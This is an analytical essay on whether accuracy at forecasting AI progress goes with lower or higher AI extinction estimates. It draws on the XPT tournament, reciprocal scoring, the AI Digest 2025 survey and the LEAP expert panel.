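Questions with very low probabilities would help less. The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does not, the groups' Brier scores will be 0.0081 and 0.0001, an advantage of 0.008 for the superforecasters. The experts' advantage on MMLU was 0.30, so it would take about 37 questions resolving this way to cancel it out.

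Questions are more useful when the typical forecast is close to the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes one such question, about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The median forecast for the best AI score was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so forecasters could lose points by guessing too high or too low.

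## Forecasters who best predicted other people's answers

Questions about benchmarks and hydrogen prices are only indirectly related to extinction by 2100. The XPT's organizers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts on the long-range questions, and scored them on how well they did. Participants with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning they predicted others' forecasts well, gave lower extinction estimates than the rest.

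### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can resolve in time to be useful. An organizer recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that do not communicate, and asks everyone the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organizer then pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. If Ruth answers 200 million and the other team's median is 150 million, her error is 50 million, whatever the true number is.

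If Ruth thinks the other team is capable and hard-working, she should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best way to predict it is to work out the truth herself. But forecasters could also match each other without doing the work, for example by all answering zero. The paper's solution is to include at least one forecaster who everyone knows will do the work. If careful researchers tend to reach the same answer, the others can match that person's answer only by doing the work too.

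The paper also models a forecaster who cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others' average, with weight π. Apart from the cost of effort, this person loses α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)², where f is their forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is the others' average. The loss is smallest when

f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π).

A forecaster who expects the others to be right on average reports an honest estimate. One who expects the others to be biased should move their answer towards what they expect the others to say. For example, someone who thinks the risk of AI extinction is 10%, but expects everyone else to say 1%, would maximize their prize by saying something close to 1%.

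This would have been a serious problem in the XPT, where participants knew that they disagreed. The organizers avoided it by asking participants for two kinds of answers to each question about the years after 2030. As Hadshar explains, participants gave their own probability and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Only the predictions of others' forecasts counted towards the reciprocal score, so a participant could put AI extinction at 10% and still score perfectly by predicting medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

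### The extinction estimates of the best predictors

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who better predicted other people's answers (those with higher "intersubjective accuracy") gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The pattern held among both superforecasters and experts, so the difference between the two groups does not fully explain it.

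The institute ranked the members of each camp by reciprocal score and compared the AI risk estimates of roughly the top fifth with those of the whole camp. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. As before, a catastrophe means the death of over 10% of humanity.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
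| All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The best predictors' median extinction estimate was about a quarter of the overall median among superforecasters and about a twelfth among experts. The difference from the other four fifths would be larger, since each group's overall median includes its best predictors. The best predictors among the experts also had a lower median than superforecasters as a whole. Overall, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but among the best predictors it was less than three times as high.

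The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave nearly the same probability of an AI catastrophe as the rest, but a lower probability of extinction. Their median for extinction was about 5% of their median for catastrophe, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. They seem to have been more doubtful that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, although the two medians may come from different people.

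These groups are small, and the median of five experts is the third-highest answer. If extinction estimates within each camp have a standard deviation of 1.75 in base-10 log odds, as the XPT's non-zero estimates do overall, a random fifth of either camp would have a median this far below the whole camp's about 10% of the time, so neither gap is convincing alone. Better evidence for a real pattern is that it appears in both camps and across risks, though the risks are not independent tests because people's estimates for them are correlated.

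### Does predicting other people go with being right?

The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is a randomized experiment in the 2021 paper. In early June of that year, 1,479 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284.

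The researchers had randomly assigned these people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners regardless of accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

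The next table shows each group's median error, standardized against the control group. More negative numbers mean smaller errors. One measure of error uses only each person's 50th percentile, and the other uses all five percentiles they gave.

| Group | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for matching outcomes (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
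| Control (433) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people paid to match superforecasters were as accurate as people paid to match reality, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. On the other measure, people paid to match superforecasters did slightly but statistically significantly worse than those paid to match reality (p = 0.03).

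Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the XPT, describes reciprocal scoring as "validated in past experiments". The experiment validated it as an incentive: people who had to predict a skilled panel's answers tried about as hard, and did about as well, as people who had to predict actual outcomes. Using it to identify good forecasters requires that the individuals who best predict the panel also predict outcomes most accurately. The paper compares groups under different incentives and does not report whether this holds for individuals.

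*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a study of a related score, the distance between a person's forecasts and the group's consensus. In the study, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each. Their distance from the consensus had a correlation of 0.66 with their Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. Part of this correlation comes from using the same forecasts for both scores. When the two scores were calculated on different questions, the correlation averaged 0.44. This is respectable, since forecasters' accuracy rankings in successive seasons of a large geopolitical tournament correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44. The consensus scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at picking out the best.

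These scores measure how close a person's own forecast is to the consensus, while the XPT's measure how well a person predicts what others think. Someone with unusual opinions who understands other people well would do badly on these scores but well on the XPT's, so the 0.44 is only a rough guide to the XPT.

Agreement with a consensus also indicates accuracy only if the consensus is not consistently wrong in one direction. If a person forecasts f, the consensus is m and the outcome is x, then

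(f − x)² = (f − m)² + (m − x)² + 2(f − m)(m − x).

The left side is the person's Brier score. The first term on the right is their distance from the consensus, and the second is the same for everyone. The third averages out over many questions if the consensus is too high about as often as it is too low. If the consensus is always too low, the third term favours people who forecast higher than the consensus.

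For example, the superforecasters gave a 7.2% probability to the score that AI systems reached on MMLU, an AI benchmark. Someone who said 7% would have matched them almost exactly but received a Brier score of 0.86, while someone who said 40% would have been far from the consensus but received a better score of 0.36.

Two independent groups of skilled forecasters can share such an error. The 2021 paper also describes a summer 2020 tournament in which two teams predicted each other's forecasts of US Covid deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

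### Comparison with measured accuracy

Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that intersubjective scores should supplement accuracy scores on questions that are hard to score objectively. Someone who gave more weight to XPT forecasters with high intersubjective accuracy would lower their estimate of AI extinction risk. Weighting by accuracy on the resolved questions would give them little reason to change it, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and risk estimates.

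Both findings could be correct even if intersubjective accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for real accuracy. The top fifth on any normally distributed score average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave extinction estimates 0.64 lower in log odds than their camp, or 0.36 standard deviations, which implies a correlation of about −0.26 between intersubjective accuracy and extinction estimates. The same calculation for experts gives −0.45, and the average weighted by camp size is about −0.3.

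Intersubjective accuracy correlated with measured accuracy at 0.44 in the study of 175 people. If the same is true in the XPT, and nothing else connects measured accuracy to extinction estimates, those two would correlate at 0.44 × −0.3, or about −0.13. With 169 participants the margin of error is about 0.15, so the XPT could easily have failed to detect a correlation that small.

The near-zero result is still some evidence against the stand-in. An observed correlation of exactly zero would be about four times as likely with a true correlation of zero as with one of −0.13. Someone who first thought these two true correlations equally likely would then give the stand-in about a 20% chance of working this well.

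### Why the best predictors were less worried

The reciprocal score may partly reward familiarity with a particular group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may have had an advantage because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That familiarity does not help them forecast AI. However, it also does not explain why superforecasters predicted experts' answers about as well as experts did. Familiarity with superforecasters might also account for the low estimates of the top-scoring experts, if the experts who knew that community best also shared its views.

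Unusual opinions could also make people worse at predicting others, since people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These participants may have judged poorly because they paid too little attention to opposing arguments, but a person can also be right about AI while misjudging how many people agree. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system winning Olympiad gold by mid-2025. Someone who gave it 50% in 2022, and assumed that most superforecasters would say something similar, would have forecast the event better than they did but would have been badly wrong about their answer.

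This tendency should also affect people who are unusually unworried. Suppose Ruth's extinction estimate is 10%, Omar's is 0.01%, and each predicts the superforecasters' median by starting from the right answer, 0.38%, and moving 30% of the way towards their own view in log odds. Ruth predicts 1.0% and Omar predicts 0.13%, so their errors are about the same size: she is too high by a factor of 2.7 and he is too low by a factor of 3. If this tendency were the whole explanation, the best predictors would have typical views and their median would be close to their camp's, but the top superforecasters' median was well below that of their camp.

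The scoring scale could produce a gap in that direction. Ruth's prediction is off by 0.66 percentage points and Omar's by only 0.25, so squaring the errors makes her penalty about seven times his. When the correct answer is 0.38%, a prediction that is too low can be off by at most 0.38 points, while a prediction of 5% is off by 4.6. Scoring in percentage points would therefore favour people who guess low on every small risk. If those people also tend to hold low estimates themselves, they would appear to be better forecasters. Scoring in log odds would remove this advantage, so recalculating the reciprocal scores this way would be a useful check.

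A more direct test would be to correlate participants' reciprocal scores with their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. The institute collected both, but its summary of the scoring study does not give the correlation, and no other published figure seems to exist. If the reliabilities were 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for reciprocal scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.27 in the data, which a study of 169 people would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, but a link that weak would give little reason to favour the extinction estimates of the people who best predicted others' answers.

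## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

A later survey could be used to compare people's accuracy on AI questions with their views of AI risk, a comparison missing from the XPT. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI capabilities to the public, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025 and to say how likely advanced AI was to turn out very badly. It ran the survey in partnership with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Nearly all the forecasts have resolved, so the organizers have both an accuracy score and a risk estimate for several hundred people.

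### Respondents and questions

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each question about a quantity. The organizers recruited through X, a newsletter and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts, which may have attracted their followers.

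According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organizers, 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

For the risk question, respondents estimated how likely it was that "overall, the impact of High Level Machine Intelligence" would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run". Three quarters of respondents gave more than 10%.

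These answers are not estimates of AI extinction risk, although *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), a forum version of the organizers' mid-year update, calls them P(doom). The question has no end date, and it covers outcomes that everyone survives. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship maintained by AI could answer 50% and still put extinction at 1%. The wording also seems to assume that HLMI will exist. These differences probably make the answers much higher than extinction estimates would be. When the organizers copied the question to the forecasting platform Metaculus, 29 people gave it a combined probability of 59.6%, whereas the median AI expert in the XPT gave 3% for extinction by 2100.

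### Results for 2025

Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would achieve on a benchmark by the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
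| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because benchmark scores often climb quickly towards the maximum once they start rising. They underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters left, and suggests that many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The survey's background information also gave the best Cybench score as 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

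The errors in this survey ran in both directions, unlike those on the XPT's four AI outcomes, so the scores should depend less on general enthusiasm about AI. This matters because answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, and respondents who expected a high score on one benchmark tended to expect high scores on the others.

The errors did not balance exactly, though. Suppose one person gives the median forecast for each of the four benchmarks scored in percentages, a second always says 10 points more, and a third always says 10 points less. The table shows their average errors, using both the 66.3% that Epoch AI originally reported for OSWorld and the corrected 72.6%.

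| Forecast | Average error with OSWorld at 66.3% | Average error with OSWorld at 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below the median | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Median | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 points above the median | 10.0 | 9.8 |

The low forecaster does worst with or without the correction. But correcting a single benchmark moves the high forecaster from clearly behind the median to slightly ahead of it, which suggests that a ranking based on five questions can be fragile.

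Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings in its preparedness framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

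Counting the CBRN question as a yes in the final results was a judgement call. OpenAI changed how it tracked these risks in April, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. The decision could affect a comparison of accuracy by risk estimate, since worried respondents may have given the question higher probabilities. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 on it, and a 10% forecast scores 0.81. Lifland, who made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason (Lifland, 2026, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

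The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* did better on a narrower question, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI alone when the actual figure was about $20 billion (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), although it was written with a few more months of information than the survey's respondents had.

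Public concern grew less than expected. The median respondent predicted 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

On a typical question about a quantity, about a third of those who answered also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained it. These respondents were therefore not badly overconfident overall, though only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result.

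### Accuracy by expected date of human-level AI

Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of respondents who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and leaderboard scores range from about −6 to 2. The 2030-or-earlier group had a mean score of −0.014 and a median of +0.023, while the later group had a mean of +0.059 and a median of +0.088. The difference in means is not statistically significant (p = 0.39), meaning that two equally accurate groups would differ by at least this much 39% of the time.

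The comparison suggests that a strong relationship between timelines and forecasting accuracy is very unlikely. A p-value of 0.39 means that the gap of 0.073 is about 0.86 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.085. The 95% range for the true gap therefore runs from 0.24 in favour of the later group to 0.09 in favour of the earlier one. If the comparison included about 400 people, the gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04 between expecting HLMI late and forecasting benchmarks well, with a margin of error of 0.10.

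The later group's small lead could also depend on when Epoch AI calculated it. People with early timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the correction to OSWorld should help them. If the published averages were calculated before the correction, recalculating them would probably narrow the lead or even reverse it.

None of this compares respondents by risk estimate. Ruth might expect HLMI in 2028 and give a 2% chance of an extremely negative outcome because she thinks people will keep such systems under control. Omar might expect it in 2045 and give a 40% chance because he thinks they won't. Grouping respondents by timeline would put Ruth with those who expect fast progress and Omar with those who expect slow progress, regardless of their risk estimates.

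A comparison by timeline could miss even a sizeable difference between worried and unworried respondents. Suppose that worried people score 0.3 better than unworried people with the same timelines, and that 60% of the early group and 40% of the late group are worried. The early group would then score better by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.06. This is less than one standard error, so the published comparison would be unlikely to reveal it.

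The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts is an incomplete test even of their timelines. Epoch AI points out that people can expect HLMI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it, not because they expect low scores. It gives the example of Lifland, whose timelines are short, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

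### The missing comparison by risk estimate

The organizers, Binksmith and colleagues, wrote in May 2025 that the background questions would help them understand who forecast best, including by comparing people with high and low risk estimates. Their update plots the forecasts of each risk group for each question, but these plots don't show accuracy, and most of the questions were still open. Epoch AI's analysis of the final results and Lifland's summary compare scores only by timeline. Scores by risk group appear never to have been published.

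This is unfortunate, because the survey has more statistical power than the XPT. It had ten resolved questions, all about AI. If the average correlation between people's scores on different questions is 0.05, as assumed earlier for the XPT, a ten-question score has a reliability of 0.50/1.45, or 0.34. With a reliability of 0.7 for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15. A sample of 350 to 400 people would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that. The organizers could run the calculation with data they already hold, preferably using ranks or log odds rather than only comparing people above and below 10%.

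Without that calculation, the survey's overall results don't show whether people who worry about AI forecast it better. The median forecasts were good on most benchmarks, and most respondents were worried about AI, but the comparison requires a less worried group that answered the same questions at the same time and did worse. The survey's unworried minority could serve as that group, but their forecasts are already part of the medians that did well. Lifland also reasons from the group's accuracy when discussing timelines, noting that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that HLMI is roughly on track for 2030.

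### Forecasts made before and after o3

Respondents who forecast later had more information. On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much better reported results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, Lifland counts 138 who forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

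The median forecast made before o3 for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low, and o3 passed that forecast within weeks. The median forecast made after o3 was about 10 points too high. A careful forecaster who answered in mid-December could therefore easily score worse on this question than a careless one who answered in January. The news also led some people to expect too much. In early 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which copied the questions, had a combined FrontierMath forecast of 65.7% from 15 people, 25 points too high.

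The leaderboard suggests that answering after the o3 announcement was an advantage overall. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project placed 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after the announcement, so 13 of the 15 people ahead of Larsen were in that group. Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo placed 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of Kokotajlo answered afterwards. If timing made no difference, about 27 of those 40 would be expected to have answered afterwards, and a split as uneven as 33 to 7 would happen about 2% of the time.

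The timing of o3's results could create a false link between accuracy and risk estimates. Seeing the results may have improved respondents' forecasts and also raised their risk estimates. Accurate respondents would then tend to give higher risk estimates even if forecasting skill had no effect on those estimates. The effect is probably small. Suppose people who answered after o3 scored half a standard deviation better and gave risk estimates 0.3 standard deviations higher. With a third of respondents answering before o3 and two thirds after, the correlation would be about 0.03. If both differences were a full standard deviation, it would be 0.18, large enough to mistake for a real finding.

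Comparing people only with others from the same period would remove most of this problem, just as subtracting each camp's average does for superforecasters and experts. Some would remain because the survey's background figures lagged behind the news. Epoch AI thinks some respondents based their SWE-bench forecasts on the old best score of 55% because the organizers didn't update the reference numbers until several weeks after the survey opened.

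### Well-known forecasters on the leaderboard

Several people known for their views on AI did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. The table also includes three members of the AI Futures Project, ranked against people who answered in the same period.

| Forecaster | Overall place | Place within period |
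|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | not given |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 (after o3) |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | not given |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 (after o3) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 (before o3) |

Cotra's result is particularly impressive because the forecasts were registered on 13 December, a week before OpenAI announced o3. Even so, Cotra writes that they were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that the revenue forecast of about $17 billion "completely bombed". But the median respondent forecast $16 billion, so the revenue error did little to lower Cotra's score relative to other respondents. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's staff gained most on Cybench and public concern. Vollmer lost most by expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo lost most by expecting too much on RE-Bench.

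These five people's views on extinction are harder to establish. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of that year humans would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems, meaning that even a highly coordinated effort by the US military could not stop the systems. This estimate covers only one year, and such a loss of control need not kill everyone. At a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of it happening by 2100 would be about 31%, but Cotra gives no reason to think the yearly risk is constant. Neither Epoch AI nor Lifland reports risk estimates for the other four. Online lists often give Kokotajlo's estimate as 70–80%, but such lists mix estimates of extinction with estimates of broader outcomes.

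Even if all five were very worried, this would prove little. Three quarters of the survey's respondents gave a risk above 10%, so five people chosen at random would all be above 10% about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). These five were also not chosen at random. They are well known, three work for the same organization, and the staff members are included because they chose to share their names with their forecasts. There may be respondents with equally high scores and little worry about AI whom nobody writes about.

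One good year may not predict the next, either. For 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest software tasks AI systems could complete half the time would take a human 24 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra chose 24 to allow for a recent acceleration, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By early March, within weeks of being made, the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), whereas Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts had been slightly too optimistic. Other forecasters may have been just as surprised, so the miss does not show that Cotra's third place was luck.

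A second edition of the survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, should help to separate luck from skill. Its subjects include benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Once the 2026 questions resolve, the correlation between the two years' scores, among people who entered both, would give a direct estimate of the scores' reliability. All the calculations so far have used an assumed value. The organizers do not seem to have released interim results, and the AI Futures Project's list of posts up to October 2026 contains none.

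## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects new forecasts about AI from the same people every month, so it could eventually provide the comparison missing from both the XPT and the AI Digest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). When the institute published the first results that November, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

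The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in those waves, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists and the other professions. But disagreement between individual experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Because group membership explains so little of the disagreement, LEAP is better suited to comparing individuals than groups.

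### Accuracy and expected progress among the public

The LEAP researchers checked whether careless answers could explain why the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They used accuracy scores that some members of the public already had from other studies. For each question, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, between these scores and people's LEAP forecasts. All the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.27, and several were statistically significant.

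Lower accuracy scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less accurate people gave higher forecasts, and a negative correlation means that more accurate people did.

| Questions | Sign of the correlation | Who gave higher forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, Millennium Prize, AI's electricity use, autonomous vehicle trips | Positive | Less accurate people |
| Investment in AI, use of AI companions | Negative | More accurate people |

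The researchers concluded that accurate members of the public do not systematically expect more or less progress than inaccurate ones. They describe the correlations as weak. The largest accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's rankings (0.27²).

Even with a correlation of 0.27, the least and most accurate people can give noticeably different forecasts. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, a random person from the least accurate quarter would give a higher forecast than a random person from the most accurate quarter about 70% of the time. The true correlation may be higher, because measurement error lowers the observed one. If the reliabilities were, for illustration, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.7 for the forecasts, the true correlation would be about 0.46.

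The positive correlations may reflect how people answer questions about small percentages more than what they believe about AI. When the researchers wrote the questions, autonomous vehicles provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips and AI used about 1% of US electricity. Someone who answers such questions without much thought may choose a number nearer the middle of the percentage scale, and so forecast enormous growth. The investment question asks for an amount in dollars, which has no obvious middle. The companions question fits this explanation less well, since it also asks for a percentage and the starting value was only 6%.

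If this explanation is right, inaccurate people would also tend to give high extinction estimates, because extinction is another question where most careful answers are close to zero. That would link accuracy to low estimates among the public, but it would be little help in deciding whether a thoughtful forecaster should say 0.4% or 3%.

None of the correlations involves extinction or any other harm, and expected progress is a poor substitute for extinction estimates. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.27 with expecting slower progress, and expecting faster progress has a correlation of 0.3 with higher extinction estimates. If nothing else connects accuracy and extinction estimates, accuracy would have a correlation of only 0.08 with lower estimates. On investment and companions, the same reasoning would give a small correlation with higher estimates.

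### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists were asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered separately for a world with slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and one with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute, along with the medians it later published for the same event with no assumption about progress.

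| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median for 2100 rises from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress. This fivefold increase is large, but small compared with the disagreement between people. In base-10 log odds, the increase is 0.74, while the XPT's non-zero extinction estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.75. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ.

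The effect on a person's overall estimate is smaller still, because few people are certain how fast AI will progress. In LEAP's first wave, experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow progress and, by subtraction, 49% for moderate progress. If these are probabilities, an overall catastrophe risk of 5% implies a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress. Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 23% to 50%, and reduced the other two in proportion, would raise their catastrophe estimate from 5% to only 6.8%. This calculation combines medians and averages from different waves, so it illustrates the size of the effect but does not describe any real panelist.

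It also treats the 23% as a probability, but panelists were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Ruth might answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of rapid progress that everyone would recognize. Omar might be sure that progress will be moderate but answer 23% because he expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The pseudonymous writer titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread this long and complicated question, and recommended replacing it with a direct question about the probability of progress, plus questions that can be scored. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

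The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster median for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the large gap between superforecasters and experts in the XPT persists. It does give medians for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters said 70%, the experts 62% and the public 35%. These figures don't show that superforecasters now worry more than experts about extinction, because a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would involve about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 needed here. The XPT's superforecasters were also especially doubtful that a disaster would lead to extinction.

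### How expectations changed in a year

LEAP can also show how individual panelists revise their views. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those forecasts with the same people's forecasts from April and May 2026.

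| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Assuming that a majority of the panel agrees by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' median date for this is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

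Superforecasters may respond better to evidence, a habit researchers associate with accuracy. But they also started with lower estimates, so they had more to correct after the same news. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys like LEAP may help identify which experts update most appropriately. Identifying them requires known outcomes, because a large revision can be an overreaction.

Individual changes were also noisy. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels, more than twice the superforecasters' average increase. Some people probably had good reasons to lower their forecasts, but others may have read the scale differently the second time.

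A higher impact forecast also does not imply a higher risk estimate, because the scale includes benefits as well as harms. Superforecasters raised their expectations more than experts did, and they were also more optimistic. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### Linking accuracy to risk estimates

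LEAP's own questions, unlike the public's earlier scores, could link each person's accuracy on AI to that person's views about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute can score each person's forecasts as they resolve, then compare the scores with that person's answers from the ninth wave. The institute raised a similar question when discussing the XPT. It asked whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk, and it hopes to find out after the XPT's 2030 questions resolve. LEAP could provide an answer sooner, based on shorter-range forecasts.

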